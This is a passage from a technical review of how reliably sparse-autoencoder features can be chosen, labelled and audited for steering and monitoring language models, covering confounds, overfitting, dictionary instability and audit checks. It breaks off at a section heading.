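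But counting features is a crude correction because it ignores how strong they are. In the unsteered 2B model, the style features account for about half of the total feature strength on benchmark questions, compared with 16–21% in the 9B model. Blocking the adapter from half of the 2B model's activity would probably raise the loss a lot, whatever those features had in common. Removing random features with the same total strength would have shown how much of the increase is specific to style.

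The language model's sorting was also uneven. One of the researchers sorted 300 labels per category for each model without seeing the language model's answers. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, their agreement was 0.764 for style and 0.448 for alignment on the 2B model, and 0.461 and 0.548 on the 9B model. In the 9B sample, the language model found only 23 of the 67 style features the researcher counted, so the 9B experiment probably left most style features in place, which would understate their importance.

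The researcher and the language model read the same labels, so their agreement doesn't show whether the labels were right. The labels came from Neuronpedia, a public website, and had no quality scores. Computing the scores was too expensive for the project.

Ferrao and colleagues read the balance between two broad categories containing thousands of features. For the 2B model, the gap between 5.12 and 2.63 is probably too large for sorting errors alone to explain. The result is useful for understanding the training objective, but it falls far short of reading individual weights.

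### What the labels did not predict

The individual features were a poor guide to what the adapter did. In three examples, Ferrao and colleagues asked the steered 2B model about actors who started on Broadway, the names of US states and music from the 1920s. The same five features received the largest increases each time, led by one labelled as legal terminology and including another for mathematical notation. The answers lost the spaces between words and filled up with asterisks and invented names, but they didn't turn legal or mathematical.

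The researchers suggest that these features together impose a rigid format on any answer. That may be right, but they inferred it from the broken text, and someone who had only the five labels would not have predicted missing spaces.

Nothing in the labels indicated the other damage either. Accuracy on GSM8K fell from 53.5% to 7.1% on the 2B model and from 75.7% to zero on the 9B model. On AlpacaEval, the 9B model's win rate fell from 34.7% to 0.2%. Fully fine-tuning the 2B model with the same loss also reduced its GSM8K accuracy, to 4.4%, so the loss may be partly responsible for the 2B model's drop. But a fully fine-tuned 9B model scored 77.8% on GSM8K. The 9B adapter therefore learned a very different solution from ordinary fine-tuning, so it is a doubtful guide to what fine-tuning learns.

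When the adapters were retrained without access to the style features, the 9B model's AlpacaEval win rate recovered only to 5.6%. GSM8K accuracy rose from zero to 18.6% on the 9B model but fell from 7.1% to 2.0% on the 2B model. Truthfulness improved on both, though only slightly on the 9B model.

The 9B adapter retrained without style features reached a loss of 2.62, almost as low as the 2.46 with them, whereas removing those features from the finished adapter had raised the loss to 3.21. Either the optimiser found a different way to satisfy the objective or it used style features that the sorting had missed. If it found a different way, the original adapter relied on style even though the objective didn't require it.

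An earlier version of the 2B adapter also suggests that a combination shouldn't be judged by its length. That version used a different dictionary and allowed negative feature strengths. At almost the same loss (2.60), it changed more features per token (360 instead of 95) but did far less damage, keeping GSM8K accuracy at 44%. Ferrao and colleagues changed the dictionary and the constraint together, so the cause of the difference is unclear. They also couldn't read the earlier combination, because its dictionary had no labels.

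### Whether readable dictionaries steer better

Wang and colleagues tested whether SAEs with better labels also have features that steer better, as they should if labels are a good guide to steering. They trained 90 SAEs across three models, five SAE designs and six levels of sparsity. They then compared two measures for each SAE: how well its labels predicted where features fire, and the average AxBench score from steering with 100 of its features.

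The rank correlation (Kendall's $\tau$) between a dictionary's label quality and its steering success was 0.30, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.16 to 0.42. This means that the dictionary with the better labels also steered better in about 65% of pairs, where chance would give 50%. The correlation was strongest (0.54) among dictionaries with about 50 active features per token, and was not clearly present among those with several hundred. These figures are for whole dictionaries, so they don't show how well a label's score predicts the steering success of one feature within a dictionary.

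A weak link is what one would expect, because the label scores only concern when a feature fires.

Wang and colleagues then selected features by how much each one changes the model's confidence about the next token. If $p_1, \dots, p_k$ are the $k$ highest next-token probabilities, they compute

$$C_k = -\frac{1}{k}\sum_{j=1}^{k} \log p_j$$

with and without turning up the feature, and rank features by the absolute difference. For $k = 2$, probabilities of 0.5 and 0.5 give 0.69, while 0.99 and 0.01 give 2.31. The paper describes lower values as more confident, which is the wrong way round in this example, but the ranking ignores the sign, so this doesn't affect which features it selects.

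| Features used for steering | Gemma 2 2B | Qwen 2.5 3B | Gemma 2 9B |
|---|---|---|---|
| No selection | 0.133 | 0.171 | 0.142 |
| Selected by output score | 0.233 | 0.292 | 0.255 |
| Selected by token confidence | 0.328 | 0.399 | 0.289 |

On these averages, token confidence is 41%, 37% and 13% ahead of the output score. The lead may be slightly inflated, because Wang and colleagues divided the ranked features into tiers, tested them and kept the best tier for each dictionary. Like the output score, token confidence requires no label, and a feature that changes the model's confidence may not change it in a desired direction.

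They also report that the link between interpretability and steering vanishes among the selected features, with a correlation of −0.07. However, this figure compares label quality with the percentage *gain* from selection, not with how well the selected features steer. Suppose selection raises one dictionary's score from 0.2 to 0.4 and another's from 0.1 to 0.25. The first gains 100% and the second 150%, but the first still steers better. Label quality could therefore be unrelated to the gain and still predict the final score. The result does show that good labels don't identify the dictionaries that benefit most from selection.

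### Reading a finished steering vector

Many steering vectors, including differences of means, come without feature weights. Interpreting one by running it through an SAE's encoder and looking at which features fire can produce a convincing list of irrelevant features. Mayne, Yang and Mahdi (2024) showed why in *Can sparse autoencoders be used to decompose and interpret steering vectors?*

One experiment used a difference-of-means vector for corrigibility, a model's willingness to accept correction, in Gemma 2 2B. The encoder's strongest feature on this vector was number 4888, with an activation of 95. The same feature had an activation of 89 on a vector of zeros, which contains no information. Four of the five strongest features were the same for both vectors.

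The cause is the encoder's bias. Suppose every ordinary activation contributes −80 to a feature's sum, and the encoder has learned a bias of +80 to cancel it. Subtracting one activation from another to make a steering vector removes the −80, because both activations contain it. The encoder still adds 80, so the feature appears to fire strongly on an unrelated vector. Scaling up the steering vector doesn't help, because it can't restore the missing component.

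Another problem is that SAE strengths can't be negative, while a steering vector moves the model away from some features as well as towards others. Mayne and colleagues found that 51.2% of the features active on their contrastive prompts fired more strongly on the negative examples. The encoder gives these features a strength of zero, so they are missing from the reading.

They can also show up as other features. Feature 14004 fired on the negative examples, so the vector pushed against it. The direction of feature 3517 is nearly opposite to that of 14004, with a cosine similarity of −0.82, so the encoder showed the vector as pushing towards 3517. A reader would then have looked up the label for 3517, even though it hardly fired on either kind of example.

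Mayne and colleagues suggest encoding the positive and negative examples separately and subtracting the feature strengths afterwards. The encoder then receives only ordinary activations, and the differences can be negative. FGAA and SAE-SSV both start from such differences. But the result may not be equivalent to the original vector, because both encodings lose some information.

### Learning components from the vectors themselves

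In *Disentangling Steering Vectors*, Hiramatsu, Atarashi and colleagues (2026) train a small SAE, with only 16 features, on differences between activations instead of using a general-purpose dictionary. In one experiment, they used answers to biomedical questions from PubMedQA as positive examples and answers to general instructions as negative ones. They paired each positive activation with the most similar negative one in its batch, subtracted one from the other, and trained the SAE on thousands of these differences.

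Each component's label describes how steering with it changes the output. To write the label, a language model compares answers produced with and without the component turned up and describes the difference. Another test, on new instructions, checks whether that description matches what the component does.

Hiramatsu and colleagues removed components that were irrelevant, duplicated or badly described, which left two to four for each combination of model and layer. In a late layer of Qwen 2.5 7B, the remaining four concerned cell signalling, medical treatment, research findings and disease. To measure consistency, they steered answers to 128 general instructions, had a language model name the main concept that steering added to each answer, and computed how similar the named concepts were. The full difference-of-means vectors scored 0.14–0.21 and the components averaged 0.33–0.46, so the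 components had narrower effects than the vectors they came from.

Part of this gain comes from the filtering, which removes inconsistent components by design. Randomly drawn individual differences put through the same filter scored 0.19–0.39, but fewer of them survived. Singular value decomposition, a standard way to find the main directions in a set of vectors, scored higher than the SAE in three of four cases. Both methods can therefore produce readable components from the same differences, but they produced different sets of concepts. Those from singular value decomposition included environmental damage and climate change.

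The components also cover only part of the vector. The SAE rebuilt the full difference-of-means vectors with an average cosine similarity of 0.96, but it needed 9 to 14 of the 16 features to do so, and at most four had passed the filter on the biomedical data. Hiramatsu and colleagues don't report how much of the steering effect the labelled features account for. Training with another random seed gave broadly similar concepts, though six components passed the filter instead of four in both of the Qwen layers they tested. They relied on language models for every judgement and don't claim their decomposition is unique.

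### The same combination in another dictionary

Ordinary dictionaries aren't unique either, since two of them can cover the same space with different directions. Suppose the first has features along (1, 0) and (0, 1), and the second has features along (0.6, 0.8) and (0.8, −0.6). The steering vector (3, 4) has weights of 3 and 4 in the first dictionary, and 5 and 0 in the second. Its effect on the model is the same, but it looks like a mixture of two concepts to someone using the first dictionary and a single concept to someone using the second.

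Dictionary size is one reason for such differences. *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis* (Leask, Bussmann et al., 2025) gives the example of three colours and three shapes. A small dictionary can have six features, one for each colour and one for each shape, and represent a blue square with two of them. A larger dictionary can have nine, one for each combination, and represent a blue square with a single feature, which the sparsity penalty favours. Steering towards blue then means setting the weight of one feature in the small dictionary and of three in the larger one.

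They found this in real dictionaries by training a second SAE on the feature directions of the first. A feature for Albert Einstein in a GPT-2 dictionary split into parts that included scientists, Germany and famous people. The parts were similar to features in smaller dictionaries but captured only 55% of the variance in the original directions.

A small dictionary doesn't solve the problem, because it also misses some features. When Leask and colleagues compared two GPT-2 dictionaries, one with 768 features and one with 1,536, they found that 657 features in the larger one had no close counterpart in the smaller. Adding such features to the smaller dictionary tended to improve its reconstructions. The researchers recommend trying several sizes and choosing whichever suits the task.

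Even dictionaries of the same size can contain different features. In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) changed only the random seed that sets an SAE's starting values. They counted a feature as shared if its encoder and decoder directions both had a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 with those of the same feature in the other dictionary. Only 30% of features were shared between dictionaries of 131,000 features for Llama 3 8B, and 42% between smaller ones for Pythia 160M. With nine seeds for Pythia, about 35% of a dictionary's features appeared in none of the other eight.

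A good label doesn't guarantee that a feature will reappear when an SAE is retrained. One feature with no counterpart fired on abbreviated country names in US Supreme Court citations, and its label scored 0.865. Features reappeared more consistently in older SAE designs than in newer ones, and longer training also improved consistency. *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) adds that dictionaries can function similarly without containing the same features.

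*Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) discusses what would make independent training runs learn the same features. One obstacle is that feature strengths cannot be negative, so a dictionary can end up storing a direction and its opposite as two features. Features 14004 and 3517 may be such a pair.

The disagreement is less serious than the 30% suggests if the features that change between trainings have little effect. In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) trained 96 SAEs on the same layer of GPT-2. On average, a feature had a close match in about 75% of the other SAEs. Most features reappeared almost every time, while a smaller group hardly ever did. These unstable features responded mainly to surface patterns such as punctuation or fragments of words. Removing them had little effect on the model's predictions, even when the researchers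 removed four times as many unstable features as stable ones.

GPT-5 could tell stable features from unstable ones with 88% accuracy from their labels alone. A reader can therefore be more suspicious of a combination that puts its largest weights on features for word fragments than of one built on phrases and broader concepts. However, this evidence comes from GPT-2, and Paulo and Belrose found much less overlap in a larger model.

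Gerasimov and colleagues also found that the unstable features, taken together, covered much the same part of activation space in every training run, but each dictionary divided that region differently, as in the example with (3, 4). This favours reading a combination by groups of related features instead of by single weights. FSRL's comparison of style with alignment is therefore more likely to hold in another dictionary than its list of top features is. Testing this on the Gemma 2 models would require new dictionaries. The team that built the Gemma Scope dictionaries, which FSRL used, told Paulo and Belrose that all of them started from the same random seed.

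## Overfitting to the contrastive data

Even an easily understood combination of features can fail if it depends on quirks of the examples used to choose it. A feature may separate the positive from the negative examples by chance. It may track a confound, such as topic, length or answer label, that differs between the two sets along with the behaviour. Or it may track the behaviour well in the examples but not in the texts the system processes later. Collecting more data of the same kind fixes only the first problem.

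### Chance

Suppose a dictionary has 16,384 features and none of them is related to the behaviour. If a researcher tests each one at the 1% level, about 164 will pass. Running the same test on twice as many examples doesn't reduce this number, because a 1% test lets through 1% of irrelevant features at any sample size. The extra examples help if the researcher saves them for a second test, since only one or two irrelevant features would pass both.

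Fitting weights gives chance more room. Let each row of a matrix $F$ hold the feature strengths on one example, and let $y$ hold the labels. If the rows are linearly independent, which requires at least as many features as examples, then

$$F w = y$$

has a solution $w$ for every possible $y$, including random labels. For two examples with strengths (1, 0, 2) and (0, 1, 1), the weights (1, −1, 0) give scores of 1 and −1, and the weights (−1, 1, 0) give the reverse. AxBench supplies 144 examples per concept, so a probe on 16,384 features could fit any labelling of them if their feature strengths are linearly independent. With more examples than features, a linear fit can no longer match every labelling.

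Limiting the number of features used also reduces overfitting. Suppose each irrelevant feature fires on a random half of the examples. The probability that it matches all $n$ labels is $1/2^n$. A dictionary of 16,384 ($2^{14}$) features would then contain, on average, one perfect match for 14 random labels, but only about 0.000015 for 30. A few dozen examples therefore make it very unlikely that any single feature matches perfectly by chance, but a weighted sum of hundreds of features still could.

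Choosing between methods can lead to overfitting, just as choosing between features can. Kantamneni and colleagues note that they could have trained probes on many dictionaries, picked the best by its test score, and wrongly concluded that probes on features outperform probes on raw activations. They used validation data to pick instead. Even then, when training data was scarce or unbalanced, feature probes had the best validation score on up to 40 of the 113 tasks, but choosing them did not raise the average test score.

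### Correcting for many tests

The simplest correction divides the significance level by the number of tests. For 16,384 features, a level of 1% becomes about 0.00006%, and the expected number of irrelevant features that pass falls from 164 to 0.01. This strict test also excludes many relevant but weak features. A milder approach controls the false discovery rate, the expected share of irrelevant features among those selected.

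Enkhbayar (2025), in *Which Sparse Autoencoder Features Are Real?*, does this with knockoffs, artificial copies of the features. The copies have the same correlations as the originals, but their construction ignores the labels. A probe with an L1 penalty receives originals and copies together, and each feature gets the score

$$W_i = |w_i| - |\tilde{w}_i|$$

where $\tilde{w}_i$ is the weight on its copy. An irrelevant feature is as likely to lose to its copy as to beat it, so the number of scores below $-t$ estimates how many irrelevant features score above $t$. The method selects all features with a score of at least $t$, using the smallest $t$ for which

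$$\frac{1 + \#\{W_i \le -t\}}{\#\{W_i \ge t\}} \le q$$

Here $q$ is the target rate. Enkhbayar applied this method to sentiment in 4,096 sentences from film reviews, using the 512 most active features of a dictionary for Pythia 70M. At a target of 10%, it kept 129 features, so at most 11 copies beat their originals by the same margin.

An L1 penalty often gives no weight to a useful feature that resembles another one, so Enkhbayar's conclusion that the other 75% are noise or spurious correlations doesn't follow. The guarantee depends on copies that match the features' real distribution. Enkhbayar drew them from a Gaussian, whereas real feature strengths are never negative and often zero. The reported 77.4% accuracy was measured on the probe's training data, so it doesn't show how well the selection would work on new sentences.

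Another control keeps the data but randomizes the model's weights. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) is named after a 2009 brain-scanning experiment in which a standard analysis appeared to show a dead salmon responding to photographs of people. The paper tested BERT, an older language model, with random weights. Without a statistical correction, several directions in its activations correlated significantly with the sentiment of 300 film-review sentences. A probe also predicted sentiment with some success in cross-validation, probably because the activations of even a random model depend on which words a sentence contains.

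The paper recommends also running every analysis on a randomised copy of the network. If the copy gives similar results, the finding reflects the input text rather than anything the model learned. A monitor may still be useful in that case, but its success isn't evidence that the model represents the concept.

These corrections don't remove confounds. A feature that represents a confound really is associated with the labels, so it should pass a corrected test, and it passes more reliably with more data.

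### Why more pairs do not remove a confound

Consider pairs made from multiple-choice questions, where each example ends in the letter A or B. Suppose the behaviour changes the activation by $b$, and ending in A instead of B changes it by $l$. A pair whose positive example ends in A has a difference of $b + l$, and a pair whose positive example ends in B has a difference of $b - l$. If a share $p$ of the pairs are of the kind with A, the difference of means is

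$$v = b + (2p - 1)\,l$$

With $p = 0.9$, the vector contains 0.8 of the letter's direction, whether there are 50 pairs or 50,000. Balancing the letters sets $p$ to 0.5 and removes that direction from the vector.

Xenos, Plitsis and colleagues (2026), in *Contrastive Covariance Subspaces for Activation Steering*, tested this with topics. They sorted the instructions for ten AxBench concepts into five topics and built two training sets of equal size. One kept the natural mix of topics, and the other drew about 90% of its examples from one topic. Their mean-based method subtracts the average of all the concepts' means, $\mu_G$, from the target concept's mean:

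$$\delta_t = \mu_t - \mu_G$$

Steering with this vector scored 0.565 out of 2 with the natural mix and 0.306 with the skewed set. With the skewed set, the vector had a cosine similarity of 0.849 with the topic's direction, so the researchers were steering mostly towards the topic.

Their projection method filters this vector. For each concept $c$, a matrix $S_c$ records how far the activations spread from $\mu_G$ in every direction. The method compares the target's spread with the average spread of the other concepts:

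$$A_t = S_t - \frac{r}{|\mathcal{N}|} \sum_{c \in \mathcal{N}} S_c$$

Here $\mathcal{N}$ is the set of other concepts and $r$ sets how strongly their spread counts. The method keeps only the part of $\delta_t$ along the leading eigenvectors of $A_t$, the directions in which the target spreads most compared with the other concepts. Activations for other concepts also vary with topic, so the method can remove the topic without topic labels. On the skewed set, it scored 0.543, 88% of its score on the balanced set, and the direction it produced had a cosine similarity of 0.071 with the topic direction. Using topic labels to remove the topic direction directly gave a score of 0.583.

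The filter can only remove variation that also appears in other concepts' examples. If the target's examples varied in length and the other concepts' examples were all the same length, the formula would keep length as part of the target. Someone still has to collect other concepts whose examples vary in the same irrelevant ways as the target's.

### A vector that changed the answer label

In *Evaluating the Semantic Specificity of Representation Steering in Language Models*, Yuan and Vlachos (2026) describe a confound that made a steering vector appear to fix a model's reasoning. They asked Llama 3.2 1B whether a conclusion follows from a statement or contradicts it. The model correctly accepted that if Alice is a friend of Bob, then Bob is a friend of Alice, but it also accepted that if Alice is married to Bob, then Alice is married to Alice. It answered "entailment" almost every time and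 missed every contradiction.

Yuan and Vlachos computed the vector from the difference between the model's average activations on questions it got right and on questions it got wrong. The right answers were all to entailment questions, and nearly all the wrong ones were to contradictions, so the vector also separated the two labels. (Right minus wrong should point towards "entailment", the opposite of the vector's actual effect, so the printed formula may have its sign reversed.)

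Steering only on contradiction questions raised accuracy from zero to 100%. Steering on 500 entailment questions lowered accuracy from 99.6% to 40.4%, because the model answered "contradiction" to 298 of them. Steering only at the final answer token gave the full improvement, while steering only as the model wrote its reasoning gave none. On three other reasoning benchmarks, the vector had exactly the same effect on accuracy as adding a constant to the score of one label.

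Yuan and Vlachos write that no steering strength corrected the contradictions without harming the entailment answers. But for Llama they report perfect accuracy on the whole benchmark at strengths from 0.25 to 1, and a collapse only at 1.5, the strength they used. If those numbers are right, a weaker vector would have worked very well. It could still be just pushing the model towards one label, which can correct every answer if the model already favours "entailment" less strongly on contradictions than on entailments.

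They suggest balancing right and wrong answers within each label, so that the label cancels out, as in the example with letters. That would be hard to do with this model because it never answered a contradiction example correctly. Balanced pairs are a good remedy only if examples of the missing combinations exist or someone can write them.

### What shuffled labels can detect

A researcher can also shuffle the labels and repeat the whole search. If the shuffled version does as well on held-out data, the original result doesn't depend on the labels. But shuffling also breaks any link between the labels and a confound, so a confounded method will usually beat its shuffled version. This control can therefore detect a result that is due to chance, without ruling out a confound.

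As a control in the answer-label study, Yuan and Vlachos shuffled which answers counted as right. The resulting vector still corrected every contradiction, while random vectors of the same length had no effect. They explain that the shuffled vector still pointed along the label direction. This is likely because the difference between two random groups is small but lies mostly along the directions in which activations vary most, and rescaling it to a fixed length made it strong again. The result suggested a problem, but the test on entailment questions was needed to identify it.

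*Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (Braun, 2025) studied difference-of-means vectors for 36 behaviours in Llama 2 7B. Steering was more reliable when the activation differences for individual pairs pointed in similar directions. But this agreement can't rule out a confound, because a confound shared by all the pairs would also make them agree. Braun built the pairs with seven types of prompt and got clearly different directions for the same behaviour, although the vectors steered about equally well. The vectors therefore depended on how the pairs were written as well as on the behaviour.

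### Reasoning features that detect phrases

Automatic scores for dictionary features have the same weakness. In *Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?*, Ma, Liang and colleagues (2026) ranked features by how much more strongly they activate on worked solutions than on ordinary web text. The two kinds of text differ in reasoning, but also in topic and stock phrases such as "Let's break down".

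The researchers took the top 100 features for each of 22 combinations of model, layer and dataset. When they inserted a few of each feature's most activating tokens into ordinary text, 45–90% of the features became significantly more active, counting small effects. In the 14 combinations they report in most detail, the effect was large for 23–66% of the features.

They then used Gemini 3 Pro to search for counterexamples to 248 of the features that had passed this test. It generated non-reasoning text that activated a feature, and paraphrases of reasoning that did not. It classified none of the 248 as genuine reasoning features. This standard is strict because it rejects any feature that depends on wording as well as reasoning. Reasoning may also be spread over many features, which a test of single features would miss.

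Ma and colleagues offer a simplified theory of why dictionaries favour such phrases. Suppose a worked solution adds 3 units along the direction for the word "wait". It also adds 3 units of reasoning content, spread evenly over 100 perpendicular directions, which gives 0.3 along each. With a sparsity penalty of $\lambda = 1$, the best code lowers every strength by $\lambda/2 = 0.5$, but not below zero, so the word keeps a strength of 2.5 and the reasoning content disappears.

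A sparsity limit can reduce overfitting to chance patterns but increase overfitting to a confound. If one feature represents the confound cleanly but it takes fifty to represent the behaviour, a search for the best single feature will probably select the one for the confound.

### New settings and optimised weights

Examples can be free of confounds and still cover too few cases. Heindrich and colleagues searched for features that indicate whether a passage answers a question, then repeated the search with a different training set, BoolQ. Its makers had created the unanswerable questions by pairing questions with passages from similar examples, so it contained only one kind of unanswerable question. Switching to BoolQ made some of the results on other datasets much worse, even though the task and the number of examples were the same.

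*Stop Probing, Start Coding* isolates the problem in a small simulation. The training data combine concept 1 with concept 2, and concept 2 with concept 3, while the test data combine concept 1 with concept 3. Learning how the new combination looks requires data from the new setting rather than more examples of the two training combinations.

The topic and answer-label experiments both used dense vectors. Nobody seems to have published an experiment that plants a confound in the data for optimised steering weights, such as YaPO's, and measures the damage. The closest evidence on steering is from He and colleagues, whose sentiment weights still worked on reviews from another source but produced more unusable text. FSRL's reliance on style features suggests that an optimiser can pick up an incidental difference between better and worse answers, but nobody controlled how the answers differed.

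For monitoring, Kantamneni and colleagues tested whether irrelevant features caused the poor results of their L1 probes, which fit weights to features, on altered inputs. For each of three affected tasks, they kept the eight features with the largest difference in means. Claude 3.5 Sonnet labeled the features, and o1, an OpenAI model, ranked them by relevance. For detecting the phrase "living room", o1 ranked a feature for scientific equipment last.

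Cutting the probe from eight features to the most relevant one raised its AUC on altered inputs by 0.024 for living rooms and by 0.052 for judging whether a sentence answers a question. It apparently lowered the AUC by 0.077 for recognising politicians, because although the paper prints "increases", it concludes that this task needs all eight features. Pruning can remove a confound, but it can't make the remaining features work in a new setting, and the living-room feature that o1 ranked first failed on French.

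### SHIFT

In an earlier method, SHIFT (Spurious Human-interpretable Feature Trimming), people did the pruning. *Sparse Feature Circuits* (Marks, Rager and colleagues, 2024) introduced it for cases where the training data can't separate the intended signal from a confound. The test used short professional biographies, and the training set contained only male professors and female nurses. Gender therefore predicted profession perfectly, and more such data would not have separated the two.

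The researchers trained a linear classifier on the activations of Pythia 70M. They found 67 features with a large causal effect on the classifier's answers, read each feature's top examples and its effects on the output, and judged 55 irrelevant to profession. Many of these concerned gender. They set the 55 features to zero and, in a second version, also retrained the classifier on the same biased biographies. The table gives results on a balanced set of male and female professors and nurses. The worst group is the one of these four with the lowest accuracy. The last column shows how well the classifier's output predicts gender, ideally 50%.

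| Classifier | Profession | Profession, worst group | Gender |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained on the biased set | 61.9% | 24.4% | 87.4% |
| 55 features removed by people | 88.5% | 76.0% | 54.0% |
| The same, then retrained | 93.1% | 89.0% | 52.0% |
| 55 features removed using balanced labels | 88.5% | 62.9% | 54.3% |
| 55 neurons removed using balanced labels | 75.5% | 41.5% | 73.2% |
| Trained on the balanced set | 93.0% | 91.9% | 49.4% |

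People's choices of features worked as well on average as those made by a procedure with access to balanced labels, and better for the worst group. With retraining, the classifier did about as well as one trained on balanced data. The researchers could not select neurons by hand in the same way, because they couldn't tell what the neurons meant.

### Was the test too easy?

These biographies indicate gender mostly through a few words. *SHIFT relies on token-level features to de-bias Bias in Bios probes*, a later post, reports that deleting pronouns and gendered titles from the biased biographies and training a new probe, which needs no dictionary, gave 93.7% accuracy, with 89.2% for the worst group. That probe used an earlier layer than SHIFT's classifier, though. At the same layer, deleting the words gave 86.5%, below SHIFT's 93.1% after retraining.

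The post also splits the 55 features into two sets. Removing just the ten features at the embedding, where the model has only looked up each word, gave 85.6% overall and 72.3% for the worst group. Removing just the other 45 gave 84% and 58.5%. Most of SHIFT's success could therefore come from something close to deleting words.

A reply to the post agrees that SHIFT did not beat the simple baseline and raises the concern that SHIFT might fail wherever deleting words fails. It also points out that a person reading SHIFT's features can discover a confound nobody suspected, whereas someone deleting gendered words must already know that gender is the problem.

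Karvonen, Rager and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders on Targeted Concept Erasure Tasks*, had already automated SHIFT and added a second dataset of Amazon reviews, with product type and rating as the two signals. They replaced the human reader with Claude 3.5 Sonnet. After they adjusted its instructions, its agreement with human labels was 0.44 for gender and 0.58 for profession, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Dictionaries that scored well with this judge also tended to score well without it (correlation 0.81). This helps with comparing dictionaries with less effort, but it doesn't show how much a careful human reader adds.

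Concept ablation fine-tuning (Casademunt and colleagues, 2025) extends the idea from classifiers to the language model. It removes chosen directions from the activations while the model trains, so that training can't rely on them. The post lists work by Casademunt and colleagues among follow-ups with harder datasets and promising results, but describes the settings as still fairly artificial. It proposes harder targets, such as separating flattery from correctness in the models that grade answers during training. *Scalable Circuit Learning for Interpreting Large Language Models* (2026) still tests on the biographies, where its method roughly matches SHIFT with fewer features and less computation.

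### Does hand-picking escape these failures?

Picking features by hand leaves few weights to overfit, but a person who tries many candidates can still choose one that fits the contrastive data only by chance. This is harder to correct for than in an automated search, because the correction requires the number of tests, which people seldom record.

People have an advantage when a confound is easy to name. A reader could reject the gender features in SHIFT, or the formatting feature in the biology classifier, at a glance. No score computed from the biased data alone could have ruled these features out, because they scored very well on that data.

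This advantage disappears when the confound looks like the target. Suppose a person examines a feature that fires on the phrase "Let's break down". Its strongest examples are worked solutions, so "step-by-step reasoning" seems a good label. Turning the feature up may make the model write more such phrases. Its answers would then look more methodical, and the feature would also pass the steering test.

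Ma and colleagues measured accuracy while steering Gemma 3 12B with each of the three top-ranked features for one layer and dataset. On GPQA, a set of difficult science questions, accuracy fell from 37.9% to 33.3%, 20.2% or 13.6%, depending on the feature. On problems from AIME, a mathematics competition, it stayed the same with one feature and fell with the other two.

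## How an auditor could check the chosen features

The person who chose a set of features will have trouble finding mistakes in it, because the same labels and prompts that led to the choice will seem to confirm it. An outside auditor can test the features on new examples and has no preference among them, but there is no standard procedure for doing so. *Make Mechanistic Interpretability Auditable* (Lan, Oozeer and colleagues, 2026) calls for one, citing two peer-reviewed studies that gave contradictory explanations of the same behaviour in a neural network. A later study found that both explanations were partly right, but that the methods behind them were too different to compare. Researchers have tried most of the checks below in some form, though usually on their own work.

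### What the auditor needs

The auditor needs the exact versions of the model and the dictionary, because feature 4,888 in one dictionary is unrelated to feature 4,888 in another. They also need the feature numbers and weights, the layer, and the rule for applying them, such as adding or clamping for steering, or pooling and a threshold for monitoring. The developer should also supply the contrastive examples and every prompt used to compare candidates. If the weights were optimised, the auditor also needs the loss, settings and random seeds.

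The log of what the developer tried and rejected is the part most often missing. Luo, Liang and Xuan (2026) provide a good example with *STEERCHECK*, an audit protocol from August 2026. They fixed their tests before seeing the results and recorded every failed or abandoned run. Their record includes an earlier study in which both effects had the opposite sign from the one they expected.

Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen released all the text their steered models wrote and a script that recomputes every number in their paper and stops if one doesn't match. The script catches errors in arithmetic and reporting, but not a poor choice of features.

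Some checks require access to the model's activations, while others need only its outputs.

| Check | What the auditor must be able to do |
|---|---|
| Reproduce the selection | Read activations, and compute gradients if the method used them |
| Test the labels on fresh examples | Read feature strengths on new text |
| Remove one feature at a time | Change the weights and read the outputs |
| Compare with control directions | Add other vectors and read the output probabilities |
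| Measure off-target effects | Switch the steering on and off and read the outputs |
| Repeat with another dictionary | Read activations on a large amount of text, and add vectors |

A developer that wants to keep its model private could still allow the checks that need only outputs by running the auditor's weights and vectors on its own servers. To remove a feature from a linear probe, the auditor can recompute the scores from stored feature strengths without running the model again.

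An auditor who can change a model's activations can find problems that changing its inputs may miss. In *White-Box Sensitivity Auditing with Steering Vectors*, Cyberey, Ji and Evans (2026) audited models on four simulated decisions, including credit scoring and college admissions. The usual test changes words in the input that indicate a protected attribute, such as an applicant's stated gender, and it often showed little bias. Moving the activations along a direction for the protected attribute often changed the decisions substantially.

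### Reproducing the selection

The auditor first reruns the developer's score or optimiser on the same data. If this selects different features, the record is wrong or incomplete. If it selects the same features, the auditor then checks whether small changes to the data alter the selection. Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen redrew their samples 500 times and recorded how often each feature stayed in the top 50. A feature that drops out of most redraws was probably selected by chance.

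Reasonable changes to the method can matter much more than changes to the data. Mahale (2026), in *Explanation Multiplicity*, tested this on circuits, which are sets of connections inside a model that are supposed to produce a behaviour. The behaviour was GPT-2 working out which of two named people receives something. Mahale ran 15,840 combinations of settings taken from published code, and 7,561 produced a circuit. The same program then turned each circuit into the kind of statement a company might file under the EU's AI Act.

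The flip rate is the chance that two of these runs, picked at random, disagree:

$$F = 1 - \sum_c \frac{n_c}{N} \cdot \frac{n_c - 1}{N - 1}$$

Here $N$ is the number of runs and $n_c$ is the number that gave statement $c$. If six of ten runs give one statement and four give another, $F$ is 1 − (30 + 12)/90 = 0.53. Mahale measured an $F$ of 0.73. The most common statement located the behaviour mainly in early layers, and the next most common mainly in late layers.

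The evaluation metric was the most influential setting, but holding it fixed only reduced the flip rate to 0.59. Changing the random seed, which determined the sample of prompts, made almost no difference, so an auditor who varies only the seed could miss the problem.

Mahale proposes accepting a statement only if a large enough share of runs agree on it. No statement met even the most lenient threshold of 80%, and the most common one reached only 41%. The study covers one small model and one task, and nobody seems to have applied the same test to feature selection. An auditor could do so fairly easily for an automatic score by varying the pooling, the layer and the formula.

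### Testing the labels on fresh examples

To test a label, the auditor first writes new passages, before looking at any feature strengths. Some should fit the label, some should not, and some should almost fit. The test should count both false alarms and misses. Reading a feature's top examples can't reveal misses, because those examples all activate the feature. Lan and colleagues recommend checking for misses because a more specific feature can activate in place of a general one in some cases. For example, a feature for cities might not activate on "Paris" if the dictionary has a separate feature for Paris.

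A label fails if it predicts the feature's activation little better than chance, or if it predicts poorly on the kind of text the system will process. Researchers routinely test labels this way. For steering, the auditor also needs to test a description of the feature's effect, using new prompts and several steering strengths, as Hiramatsu and colleagues did for their components.

### Removing one feature at a time

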